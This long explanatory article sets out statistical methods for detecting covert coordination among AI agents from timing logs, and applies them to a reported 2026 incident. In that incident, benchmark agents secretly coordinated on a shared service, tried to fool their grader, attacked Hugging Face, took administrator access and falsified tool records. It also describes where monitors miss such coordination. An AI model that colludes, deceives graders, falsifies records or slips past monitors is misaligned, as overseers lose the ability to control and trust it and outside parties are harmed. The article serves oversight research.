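| Shift by any amount | Only if the offset is not random | Yes | Yes |
| Shift by whole days | No, if the cycle divides evenly into a day | No, if the days are alike | Yes, unless it updates at the same times every day |
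| Jitter in ten-minute windows | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shuffle responses between known events | No, if each cycle counts as an event | No, if the events come from similar hours | No, if the events are alike |

All of these methods can also hide real coordination. Two agents that secretly agreed to act at noon every day would look just like two agents with the same schedule, and a test that shifts the timings by whole days would flag neither pair.

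### Switching off a venue at random

Stock traders have the same trouble finding the source of a leak. Their software sends parts of an order to many venues within moments, so if the price then moves, any of those venues could be responsible. Polidore, Li and Chen, in *Put A Lid On It*, describe how the broker ITG tackled this with a randomised experiment. (This is a different Li from the author of the Moltbook study.)

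For 70% of large orders, ITG's software switched off one randomly chosen dark pool for the first 30 seconds. The other 30% ran as usual and served as controls. ITG then estimated the probability that, in the first ten seconds, the price would move against the order by more than half the gap between the best buying and selling prices. If this happened less often with a particular pool switched off, that pool was probably leaking.

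Three pools met this standard. They had looked unremarkable on the usual measure, which scores a pool by how the price moves after each fill. Polidore and colleagues explain that this measure can improve a pool's score when it leaks information. If a trader buys and the price then rises, the fill looks like a bargain, even if it caused the rise and made the rest of the order more expensive.

Randomisation controls for shared causes that nobody has identified. News, busy periods and rival orders affect the price, but they can't affect which pool the software picks at random. With enough orders, these causes will be about equally common whether a given pool is on or off. Zovko's backtest lacked this protection.

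The results need some caution, partly because ITG sold trading services and its article, labelled "thought leadership", presents the experiment as a reason to trust the firm's approach to dark trading. The article identifies the three pools only by letter. ITG used more than 20 pools, so at the 5% level about one would look leaky by chance. Switching off a pool also sends its share of the order elsewhere, so the experiment compares each pool with whatever replaced it.

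The method also needs a lot of data, as ITG acknowledges. Suppose there are 20 pools, and each is switched off for 3.5% of orders. If the price moves away after 20% of ordinary orders, and switching off one leaky pool reduces this to 18%, ITG would need roughly 96,000 orders for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A firm that trades constantly can collect that many, but few overseers of AI agents could collect comparable data.

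### Delaying what agents share

The equivalent experiment with agents is to delay or withhold a resource they might be using to communicate. Suppose an overseer suspects that A leaves information for B in a shared folder. Each time A writes to the folder, the system tosses a coin, and on heads it hides the new file from B for ten minutes.

Suppose A writes 40 files and 20 are delayed. B acts within two minutes after 12 of the 20 files it could see immediately, and after 3 of the 20 delayed ones. If the delay made no difference to B, a random split of the 40 files would produce a gap this large in that direction only about 0.4% of the time. This calculation doesn't need a background rate, and it is correct whether B acts at regular intervals, in bursts or at random, because it relies only on the randomness of the coin.

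Delaying B's access to the files is more informative than blocking it. If B reacts to the delayed files about ten minutes late, it almost certainly learned of them through the folder. With a complete block, B may do less because it needed the files for its ordinary work.

The overseer can also use delays to separate a common feed from a direct link. They could delay a price feed to B alone by a random amount, which would make B act later if it were reacting to the feed. If B still acts right after A, before the new price reaches it, B must be getting the information some other way or acting on a schedule. In the two-clock example, the overseer could wake A at a random time in each cycle and check whether B's wake-ups shift too.

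These effects are probably larger than the two percentage points in the ITG example, so dozens of trials might be enough, compared with tens of thousands for ITG. The effects would be smaller if the agents had several channels and the overseer delayed only one, so a negative result doesn't rule out coordination, just as switching off one dark pool doesn't test for leaks in the others.

Experiments like this also disrupt the agents' work. A late price can lose money, and an agent that can't find a file may keep retrying or do the job without it. Delaying safety alerts or approvals would usually be unacceptable. The delays have to be short enough to tolerate but longer than the agents' normal variation in speed. The trials also have to be far enough apart that a file delayed in one doesn't arrive during the next. Agents might also notice the interference and change their behaviour.

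The biggest limitation is that the overseer must control the resource. A company can delay files on its own system but not on a competitor's. On a shared marketplace, only the operator could run the experiment, and it would need rules that let it treat some participants' messages differently at random. An overseer with only an action log can't run it.

Even after a clear result, the overseer still has to check whether B had permission to use the folder in that way.

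## Testing many pairs of agents and setting the alarm

A trader who runs the waiting-time test on 20 dark venues at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. This does little harm, because the trader can avoid a good venue for an afternoon and then go back. An overseer with 1,200 agents has 1,438,800 pairs to test, since any agent could be informing any of the other 1,199, counting A informing B separately from B informing A. Even if no agents coordinate, testing every pair at the 5% level will raise about 72,000 false alarms.

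The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair then triggers an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.000000035, which keeps the chance of any false alarm among all the pairs to at most 5%.

Fisher's method can produce p-values that small by combining 31 waits with a p-value of 0.1 each, or four with a p-value of 0.001. But when an agent needs five seconds for a model call, its wait can have a p-value of 0.001 only if it normally performs the action less than once every 83 minutes. So the overseer will usually have to rely on many weak coincidences, and the triggers from A that B ignores will dilute them.

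### How many triggers the test needs

The *power* of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when coordination is present. Suppose B performs some action every ten minutes on average, as a Poisson process, and one in ten of A's triggers also provokes B to perform it within a minute. The overseer counts how many triggers B follows within a minute. An unconnected agent acting at the same average rate has a 9.5% chance of following each trigger, while B has an 18.6% chance, which is the 10% of triggers that provoke it plus 9.5% of the other 90%.

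The overseer needs about 212 triggers to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. A common shortcut based on the normal distribution gives about 185, but the chance of detection with 185 triggers is only 70% by the exact binomial calculation. The table shows how the number of triggers needed changes with B's speed, if the window is just long enough to catch every provoked reaction.

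| Window | Chance of a response if unconnected | Chance if coordinating | Triggers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.17% | 10.1% | 27, for 77% power |
| 1 minute | 9.5% | 18.6% | 212 |
| 6.4 minutes | 47% | 53% | About 1,400 |

Slow reactions therefore take a long time to detect. If A produces ten triggers a day, 212 triggers take three weeks and 1,400 take more than four months, by which time the agents' instructions or models may well have changed. The one-second row applies to scripts, since a model can rarely read a message and act on it within a second. With the Bonferroni threshold for 1,438,800 pairs, the one-minute window requires about 530 triggers.

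*CT-NOR* (2012) used this kind of window count as a baseline for a more elaborate method, which looked for dependencies in the traffic of about 500 machines at Microsoft Research in Cambridge. For 13% of the links, the only evidence was a single packet. A count can't detect a link from one occurrence unless the response is so rare that a single coincidence in timing is enough evidence.

### How many alarms are real

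Even a fairly strict test can produce mostly false alarms if coordination is rare. Suppose 100 of the 719,400 unordered pairs coordinate, and the overseer tests each pair once with 80% power and a 0.1% false alarm rate. The test flags about 80 of the coordinating pairs and 719 of the others, so about one alarm in ten is correct.

The Bonferroni correction would remove nearly all the false alarms, but with the same 212 triggers per pair it would find only about 11 of the 100 real pairs. A compromise is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flagged pairs that are innocent. The usual procedure, due to Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows for a rate of 10%:

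1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.1/*m*, the second smallest with 0.2/*m*, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is below its limit, and flag that pair and every pair before it.

The limit rises when many pairs have tiny p-values, because a few false alarms among many correct ones do little harm.

| Rule, with 212 triggers per pair | Real pairs flagged | Innocent pairs flagged |
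|---|---|---|
| p-value below 0.001 | About 80 | Up to 719 |
| False discovery rate of 10% | About 35 | About 3 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | About 11 | Almost always none |

Another option is to retest the 799 flagged pairs on new data. If the second test has the same power and false alarm rate, it will keep about 64 real pairs and probably no more than one or two innocent ones. The retest removes flukes, but it will still flag any pair with a lasting shared cause, such as two schedules a few seconds apart.

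Rubin-Delanchy and Heard (2014), in *A test for dependence between two point processes on the real line*, tried false discovery control on a timing test of emails. They took the 2001 emails of one busy employee at the energy company Enron and asked whether a message from one of 12 contacts tended to prompt the employee to write to the same contact or another of the 12, which gave 144 combinations. The test used only the times of the emails, but the researchers could check the results against the subject lines.

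Rubin-Delanchy and Heard controlled the false discovery rate at 10%, which left 18 links. Ten were replies to the sender, as expected. One of the other eight was a convincing case of passing information on. The employee received an email headed "California Update" from one contact and within about an hour wrote to another under the same heading. Only one more of the eight had matching subject lines. In another link, which they call a false positive, the first email forwarded a report, and the supposed response, more than 41 hours later, was about a hearing.

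At a 10% false discovery rate, about two of the 18 links should have been false. The true number is probably higher, though emails with different subject lines can still be related. The researchers partly blame their background model, which followed the employee's daily and seasonal rhythm but not short bursts of email. False discovery control relies on accurate p-values, so it doesn't correct for a poor background model.

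A good background does help. One contact had sent the employee 14 emails and received nine, some only hours apart, but the test gave a p-value of 0.28 because the closest ones fell in July, when the employee was busy. The subject lines suggested that these emails were unrelated.

### When the p-values depend on each other

Fisher's method assumes that the p-values it combines are independent, so it raises too many false alarms when several triggers share a response. The same problem arises when several dark fills precede a single lit print. If ten triggers share one response and have nearly the same p-value, a combined test at the 5% level raises a false alarm 21% of the time. At the 0.1% level it does so 10% of the time, which is a hundred times the intended rate, so the relative error grows as the overseer makes the threshold stricter. *A Unified Combination Framework for Dependent Tests*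 (2024) warns of "severe size distortion", a large gap between the real and stated false alarm rates, when analysts ignore dependence.

The overseer can often avoid the problem by counting differently. Rubin-Delanchy and Heard measure the time from A's most recent trigger to each of B's actions, and test whether too many actions fall soon after a trigger. Each response then counts once, however many triggers came before it. Messager, Georgiou and Berthouze (2019), in *A new method for the robust characterisation of pairwise statistical dependency*, keep every combination of trigger and response but calculate exactly how much the number of close combinations should vary by chance. Their formula works for short records with few events, but it assumes that events are equally likely at any time, so bursts would make its results unreliable.

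If the dependence is unavoidable, some ways of combining p-values are less sensitive to it. The *Cauchy combination* converts each p-value to tan(π(0.5 − *p*)), averages the results, and converts the average back to a p-value. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) explains that this works because the average has the same distribution whether the p-values are independent or all identical.

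In exchange for this tolerance, the Cauchy combination can't build a case from many weak coincidences, which are what slow agents mostly produce. Five p-values of 0.1 combine to 0.1, where Fisher's method gives 0.011, and 31 of them still combine to 0.1. The Cauchy combination does suit a few striking coincidences. One p-value of 0.001 and four of 0.5 combine to about 0.005, compared with 0.036 by Fisher's method.

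It is also not safe in every situation. According to *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values* (2024), it is valid for independent p-values and a wide range of dependent ones, but simulations suggest it can be too lenient in some cases. *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023) proves that under certain kinds of dependence the error disappears as the threshold gets stricter, which is reassuring when testing a million pairs.

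The results for different pairs also depend on one another. If B happens to be unusually active during the test, its waits shorten in all 1,199 pairs where it is the responder. False alarms then come in clumps, with none one week and dozens the next, even if their long-run average is as intended.

Shuffling the log can account for both kinds of dependence. The overseer shuffles the whole log in a way that preserves its bursts and shared rhythms, scores every pair of agents, and records the highest score. After a thousand repetitions, they set the alarm at the level that the highest score exceeded in only 5% of the shuffled logs. This level allows for the bursts and rhythms because the shuffled logs still contain them. The scores have to be on a common scale, or the busiest agents will always have the highest.

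Shuffling each pair separately would be far more work, because a p-value from shuffles can't be smaller than about one divided by the number of shuffles. Each pair would need about 29 million shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) used 100,000 random draws per comparison, so their p-values couldn't go below about 0.00001. They compared the posts, hashtags and links that Twitter accounts shared, allowing for each account's activity and each item's popularity. Two pairs of accounts had the same similarity score, about 0.74, but the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair had one above 0.9, because busy accounts overlap a lot by chance.

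Silva and colleagues then multiplied the p-values across types of evidence and across each account's partners. They acknowledge that the product isn't a calibrated p-value, and use it only to rank accounts by suspicion. The ranking placed a random account from a known influence operation above a random ordinary account about 75% of the time, averaged over nine operations. The figure was 97% or more for operations attributed to Cuba and Venezuela, but about 34%, worse than chance, for one of those attributed to Iran. An overseer could use such a ranking to decide which agents to review first, but not to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

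Ghanem proposes setting the threshold empirically, by running the detector on control episodes known to contain no collusion and choosing the score that only one in a thousand of them exceeds. This takes about a thousand realistic control episodes. The proposal is untested, since the results in the paper are placeholders.

### Looking for groups instead of pairs

Larger groups are easier to detect than pairs. Suppose each of the 1,200 agents independently opens a particular database about once an hour. On average, about three will open it in any ten-second window. The chance that 20 or more do so in the same window is about one in two billion, and the chance of this happening at least once in a day's 8,640 windows is about four in a million. One such event is therefore enough to raise an alarm, whereas a test on any two of those agents would find only a single, unremarkable coincidence.

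This test gives a false alarm whenever something other than covert coordination, such as a scheduler or a news item, activates many agents at once. The tests that work in practice therefore check for a more specific pattern.

SynchroTrap, a system that ran at Facebook and Instagram for more than ten months, has the best record. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Two accounts' actions match if they involve the same object, such as a page or an internet address, and happen no more than a set time apart, such as an hour. The system measures what fraction of two accounts' actions match over a week or so, links accounts with a high fraction, and flags any linked cluster above a certain size. It skips most of the possible pairs because it compares only accounts that have an object in common.

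In one month SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Security specialists inspected a random sample of the flagged accounts and judged more than 99% of it malicious. The sample doesn't show how many malicious accounts the system missed. The campaigns also often involved thousands of accounts repeating the same action, while a company's overseer may be looking for two or three agents that do different things.

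A similar approach can detect botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under remote control. Gu (2008) built *BotSniffer* on the observation that computers in the same botnet communicate and attack at about the same times and in similar ways. It detected real botnets with few false positives. *Darknet Traffic Analysis A Systematic Literature Review* (2023) reports that tests for abrupt changes also find botnets at a high rate, because many machines start probing the network together when a command arrives. These methods need repeated commands, so they have little data on a botnet whose controller is rarely online.

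Research on social media also suggests using shorter time windows and choosing actions that are hard to explain innocently. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) uses shorter windows to limit chance links between ordinary users, and also looks for combinations, such as the same hashtag and the same link in one post. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020) gives an example of an innocent match, in which share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from people who don't know each other. A common template or a shared tool could have the same effect among agents.

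Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) screened 27,270 agents on Moltbook, which make about 372 million pairs, and found 160 pairs that were active in more than half of the same ten-minute windows. This score measures similarity without testing whether the overlap could be due to chance. Without a minimum number of posts, two agents that each posted once, in the same window, would get a perfect score. *MoltGraph* (2026) provides a dataset of Moltbook activity for developing better detectors of operators whose agents comment on and upvote the same content within minutes.

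More elaborate models can learn the groups from the data. Zhang, Sharma and Liu (2021), in *VigDet*, fit a model of event times that assigns accounts to coordinated groups. They note that most accounts act too rarely for such models to work well alone, so they add prior knowledge about what coordination looks like. An overseer whose agents rarely act would have the same shortage of data.

### Checking the log every day

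So far the overseer has tested a fixed amount of data once. In practice they would want to check every day, or continuously with software, and raise the alarm as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary p-value this causes many more false alarms, because each check is another chance for luck to push the p-value below the threshold. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) found that in simulated drug trials with 20 checks, the false alarm rate rose from the intended 2.5% to between 13% and 15%. If an overseer kept checking forever, a false alarm would eventually be almost certain for every pair.

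If the looks are planned in advance, the overseer can use a stricter threshold at each one. If not, they can use *e-values*. An e-value is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no link, so a large value is evidence of one. Sokolova and Sokolov explain it as the winnings from a series of fair bets.

Take the agent that acts every ten minutes. The overseer starts with an imaginary dollar, and at each trigger bets that B will respond within a minute. If B does, the money is multiplied by 1.95, and if not, by 0.9. An unconnected agent responds to 9.5% of triggers, so the average multiplier is

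0.095 × 1.95 + 0.905 × 0.9 ≈ 1

and the overseer can't expect to make money. If one trigger in ten provokes B, the money grows by about 4% per trigger.

By Ville's inequality, the chance of *ever* turning $1 into $1,000 in a fair game is at most one in 1,000. The overseer can thus raise the alarm whenever the total reaches $1,000 and keep the false alarm rate at or below 0.1%, no matter how often they look. At the growth rate above, reaching $1,000 takes about 180 triggers on average. The Bonferroni threshold for all the ordered pairs is $29 million, which takes about 450 triggers. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that when the multipliers come from comparing two specific hypotheses, as they do here, the method is the same as a sequential test that Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

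This flexibility usually reduces power somewhat. In Sokolova and Sokolov's trials with 20 planned looks, e-values detected a real effect 72% of the time, compared with 86% for a method designed around those looks. E-values did better under continuous monitoring, which is closer to an overseer's situation. The loss also depends on how well the bets match the true effect, according to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), so an overseer who bets on strong coordination may miss weak coordination.

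E-values are also convenient for dependent evidence, because the average of several e-values is still an e-value no matter how they depend on each other. If five triggers share a response, the overseer can average their e-values and use the result as a single bet.

But the bets are fair only if the background rate is right at the moment of each bet. If B is twice as active as the overseer believes, the money grows about as fast for a pair that isn't coordinating as it should for one that is. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) helps with part of this problem by showing that if several Poisson processes speed up and slow down together, the chance that the next event comes from a particular one stays constant. An overseer could compare B with three similar agents that are normally as active. If B produces a quarter of the group's actions at most times but half of them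 just after A's triggers, a change in activity shared by the whole group can't explain the difference.

Over months, the overseer also has to decide when to update the background. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this choice in simulations of agents that learned from each other, though they monitored the agents' answers rather than their timing. A background fixed at the start kept raising alarms as the agents learned. Updating it with recent behaviour avoided those alarms, but any lasting change soon became part of the background, and a gradual enough change might never raise an alarm. Similarly, a timing test could stop detecting covert coordination that continues for months. The overseer could keep an old background alongside the recent one and investigate any pair that looks unusual against only one of them.

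### What to do when the alarm goes off

An alarm should start an investigation, so the test should raise no more alarms than the overseer can investigate. At 15 minutes per pair, investigating the 799 alarms from the 0.1% test would take about 200 hours, while the 38 from false discovery control would take less than ten.

After an alarm, it makes sense to start with the explanations that are easiest to check, such as duplicate records, a shared schedule or an outage. If A's trigger was opening a confidential file, the next step is to check whether B could have learned about it through a shared folder, a message or a common tool, and whether anyone authorised B to use that route. If there was no route, either the alarm is a coincidence or the overseer's map of the system is incomplete, and the second possibility is worth investigating.

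Then the investigator should read whatever content is available. For the Enron emails, a subject line was often enough to tell a real link from a false one. On Moltbook, *Agents in the Wild* found 136 agent names posting the same cryptocurrency command a total of 2,411 times, a pattern that can be recognised without a timing test. Content can also be inconclusive, as it was for the four accounts that Li linked.

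Investigators who know that a pair has raised an alarm may see coordination in ordinary messages. To guard against this, the overseer can mix in some unflagged pairs without saying which they are. If the investigators find the unflagged pairs suspicious as often as the flagged ones, either their judgement or the alarm is unreliable. The unflagged pairs also give a rough idea of what the test misses. The inspection of SynchroTrap's results could not do this because it covered only flagged accounts.

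During the investigation, the overseer can take steps that are easy to reverse, such as keeping more detailed logs or requiring approval for the action that raised the alarm. Shutting down both agents because of timing alone would usually be a mistake, since nine alarms in ten may be false. If the content and access records are inconclusive, the overseer can delay a shared resource at random or keep updating the pair's e-value. New evidence multiplies the existing total, so the overseer doesn't have to start again from one dollar.

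## What timing has caught and what it misses

The best documented case of covert coordination among AI agents began on 8 July 2026, during tests of hacking ability at OpenAI. The company had tens of thousands of agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a target program through a specified flaw. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and some of these agents found they could leave messages for each other in a shared service that OpenAI provided for installing software.

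The fullest account of what they did there is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the agents' records. In less than a week, about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, followed coordinators and looked for ways to deceive the program they thought would grade them. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, mainly hoping to learn how the grading worked. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. A few considered alerting a human, but METR found none that did.

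### What raised the alarm

The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, which is a search for reachable machines on a network | Staff traced it to the agents but advised that the test could continue |
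| 4–5 July | The agents overloaded the shared service and it failed | OpenAI wiped the board, closed a security hole and resumed testing on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion | It shut the agents out |
| 19 July | A security tool reported unusual requests involving identities and permissions | OpenAI stopped the tests and made the connection to Hugging Face the next day |

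Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses on the May and June warnings, which OpenAI concedes could have led to an earlier response. The July outage did lead to an investigation, but according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, the company believed it had fixed the problem. The agents built a new board within two days.

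None of these accounts mentions a test of whether one agent acted too soon after another for the timing to be chance. The port sweep and the outage attracted attention because of what the agents did and how much they did. OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack because both companies had found the same stolen credentials.

Timing may have played a small part in detecting an intrusion at Hugging Face. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company says it uses language models to sort through security data, and that a correlation between several signals revealed the intrusion. Signals can be correlated because they occur close together in time, but the company doesn't give details. Timing played a clearer part after the alarm, when the company's own AI agents reconstructed the sequence of events from a log of more than 17,000 actions.

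OpenAI believes that monitoring the agents' reasoning would have worked best. It now uses models to read other models' reasoning, and it reports that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since METR found that agents often wrote openly about breaking the rules. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false alarm rate with the claim. An overseer also could not use such a monitor on another company's agents.

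### What a waiting-time test might have shown

Someone who could read the message board would not have needed statistics to detect the coordination. The messages were in abbreviated English, and agents began them with the same two letters so that the messages would appear first in a listing. A timing test would have been useful only to someone who could see when agents contacted the shared service but not what they wrote.

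The board was too busy for the simplest version of the test to reveal much. That version times the next message from anybody, as a trader times the next lit print. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, about one every nine seconds. An agent needs about five seconds for a model call, and if the messages came at random, an unrelated one would arrive within that time in 42% of cases.

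Testing one pair of agents at a time would have reduced this problem, but most pairs produced too little data. The 53 agents each posted about once every eight minutes on average, so if agent B posted a minute after agent A, the p-value would be about 0.12. The average agent sent only about 50 messages over the whole incident, whereas the test needed 212 triggers in the earlier example of an agent that reacts to one trigger in ten. A few agents sent many more messages, including one coordinator that handed out hundreds of assignments, so an overseer might have had enough data to test whether others tended to act after its messages.

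Reaction times also varied widely. On 10 July, one agent set up a mailbox on the board and asked others to leave their replies there. Another agent working on the same task first used it about five hours later. When a different agent set up a mailbox that day, another agent copied the idea after about seven minutes.

The move to attack Hugging Face was slow too. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents posted stolen Hugging Face credentials on the board at 05:04 UTC on 11 July. METR found that participation began to climb rapidly at about 06:00 and that joining peaked between 08:00 and 09:00, when 100 agents started. A one-minute window after the post would have missed nearly all of them. An agent can't react to a message until it next looks at the board, so the window should start when the agent reads the message. In the log, that read might look like an ordinary request to the shared service.

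A test for groups would have been far more powerful. If the 700 agents had each decided independently to contact Hugging Face, at random moments during the five days the board was active, about six would have started in an average hour. The chance of 100 starting in any one hour would have been practically zero.

That result would have ruled out chance but not a shared cause. Nearly all the agents ran on one of two models, they were working on the same benchmark, and OpenAI had launched them in large batches. An agent could also work out for itself that Hugging Face might hold something useful. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, so many of the agents had the same reason to start looking for another way.

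The group test would also have been largely unnecessary, because no agent had permission to attack Hugging Face and a single attempt would have justified an alarm. Timing is more useful when each action is acceptable on its own, as with the supplier agents whose bids all look reasonable.

Timing might have helped Hugging Face in another way. According to OpenAI, a program that the agents ran on Hugging Face's servers checked for new commands every five seconds. The intervals between such regular checks have a coefficient of variation near 0, which a security team can look for in network records. This method looks for regular intervals rather than short ones. Hugging Face doesn't list such regularity among the signs that gave the agents away.

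### Problems with the incident's records

A timing test would have been hard to run on METR's transcripts, which gave an approximate start and end time for each agent but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it couldn't reconstruct those with the time and computing power available, so they looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, such as in a reply from a web server, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly.

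They checked this method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 90% of the errors were no more than about a minute, and the largest was about nine hours. The first two figures are somewhat low because the known times tend to cluster, so the check favoured stretches that were easy to estimate.

Errors of 12 seconds would matter little in a test with a window of several minutes, but they would make it impossible to detect reactions that take a few seconds. The even spacing could do more damage, because it smooths out the bursts and short waits that the test measures. The entries on the message board had their own creation times, so an analyst could at least have tested the timing of posts to the board. OpenAI would have had to record exact times from the start to make everything else testable.

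The log also records a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopping at once at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. They came from two batches that had started at different times, and METR saw no sign that they expected to run out of resources together. It suspects that some outside process shut them down but doesn't know what. A test based on simultaneous stops would have counted this as overwhelming evidence of coordination, though the agents probably had nothing to do with it.

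Crashes caused similar trouble. The isolated environments in which the agents ran sometimes reset, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased its recent records. METR estimates that this erased the records of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. The losses weren't random, because the resets mostly came in waves that affected many agents at once. The two largest waves came around the night of 10 July.

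METR found that agents had falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, though it may have missed subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs, because METR did see altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave it.

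A false record might show the right time but the wrong action, so a test for a particular kind of action would miss it. The overseer can guard against this by taking times from a system that the agents can't alter. The shared service's own records would have been an obvious choice, but by 13 July the agents had obtained administrator access to the service.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and used roughly $400,000 worth of model calls to analyse them. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it misled them. Even a rough timing test might have saved them some work by suggesting which transcripts people should read first, and it wouldn't have relied on a model that could mislead them.

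### Synchronised accounts at Anthropic

Synchronised activity helped expose a covert operation in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing this with Claude.

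Anthropic noticed that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek produced synchronised traffic, had identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. It took the coordinated timing as a sign of load balancing, in which a program spreads requests over many accounts to get more work done and attract less attention.

Timing was one clue among many. Anthropic attributed the three campaigns using IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It used the metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. The prompts were also evidence, since tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts, even if a single such request looks innocent.

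Anthropic doesn't report how closely the accounts' activity matched, or how often ordinary accounts match as closely by chance. So although investigators found timing useful, we can't tell from this case how well a timing test would work alone. Anthropic mentions synchronised traffic only in DeepSeek's campaign, which was the smallest, with about 150,000 exchanges, or roughly 1% of the total. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its 3.4 million exchanges harder to recognise as one operation.

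The MiniMax case involves a delay after a known trigger. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A quick switch isn't suspicious by itself, because releases are public and ordinary customers switch too. To use it as evidence, Anthropic would have to compare MiniMax's accounts with those of other heavy users. Anthropic had attributed the campaign to MiniMax in other ways, and checked that attribution by comparing the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product plans.

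In all three campaigns, a company directed the accounts, so any match in their timing came from a shared controller. This didn't matter to Anthropic, which only needed to know which accounts belonged together. The four Moltbook accounts may also have had a shared controller.

### How much any test could detect

Better statistics can't always make up for weak evidence. If coordinated agents leave almost the same logs as innocent ones, no test can reliably tell them apart, and information theory puts a limit on how well any test can do:

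detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + √(*D*/2)

Here *D* is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how different the two kinds of log are. Each possible log has a ratio, which is its probability if the agents are innocent divided by its probability if they are coordinating. *D* is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over the logs that innocent agents produce. It is zero if coordination makes no difference to the log.

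The limit applies to any test, however complicated, because a test amounts to a list of logs that set off the alarm. The detection rate is the probability that coordinating agents produce a log on the list, and the false alarm rate is the probability that innocent agents do. The gap between these rates can't exceed the largest gap that any possible list would give, which is at most √(*D*/2) by Pinsker's inequality.

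If *D* is 0.005 for a single decision by an agent, the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most 0.05, so a test with a 1% false alarm rate would catch at most 6% of coordinating agents. For independent decisions the divergences add up, so long observation can turn very weak evidence into a useful test. After 100 decisions, *D* is 0.5 and the maximum difference between the two rates is also 0.5. After 400, the formula sets no limit.

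The limit is optimistic because a test may need more triggers than the limit suggests. In the earlier example, an agent acts every ten minutes on average and reacts to one trigger in ten within a minute. Checking whether it responds within a minute gives a *D* of about 0.032 per trigger. For an 80% detection rate with a 0.1% false alarm rate, the formula gives a minimum of about 40 triggers for any test of these responses, but the actual test needed 212.

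The gain from long observation also depends on the decisions being independent, and wake-ups set by two regular clocks are not independent. The agents have to stay the same too, but in the July incident most of the important ones ran for only a few days.

Agents can also coordinate without changing the timing of their actions. *D* is then zero for a log that contains only times, and more timing data won't reveal the coordination. A log that also contained messages, outcomes or the models' internal states might show a difference.

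Ghanem applies this kind of reasoning to agents that hide messages in ordinary behaviour. Agents can make their logs look more innocent, but only by sending less information each round. Ghanem therefore expects that below some rate of hidden communication, an outside observer can detect it no better than chance. Ghanem proposes a detector that combines five kinds of evidence: the timing of actions, the pattern of tool calls, the wording of messages, whether an agent's outputs predict the result over repeated runs, and whether it matters which agent did what.

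This is the closest published design to a timing test for AI agents. The paper's score of 0.74 for a detector that uses timing alone is one of its placeholders, which readers could easily mistake for results.

### Detectors that use other evidence

Other researchers have built detectors that don't depend on timing. They need different information, and each has its own blind spots.

*Colosseum* measures *regret*, which is roughly how far an outcome falls short of the best one available. An overseer can calculate regret without examining the agents' internals, but has to know what the best outcome would have been. Regret can also come from incompetence, and measuring it would not detect collusion that leaves the outcome no worse.

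*Audit the Whisper* (Tailor, 2025) runs the same group of agents many times and combines several tests of the text of their messages. Ghanem notes that the method needs no access to the models, but that it covers only one family of hidden codes and its agents had no tools. Repeated runs are easy in a laboratory, but in a real deployment the overseer may see a particular negotiation only once.

CASPIAN, the monitor by Venkatesh and colleagues, maps how agents can influence each other. It looks for much the same thing as a timing test, and it could help show how information got from one agent to another. But to do this in the July incident, its map would have had to include a service for installing software.

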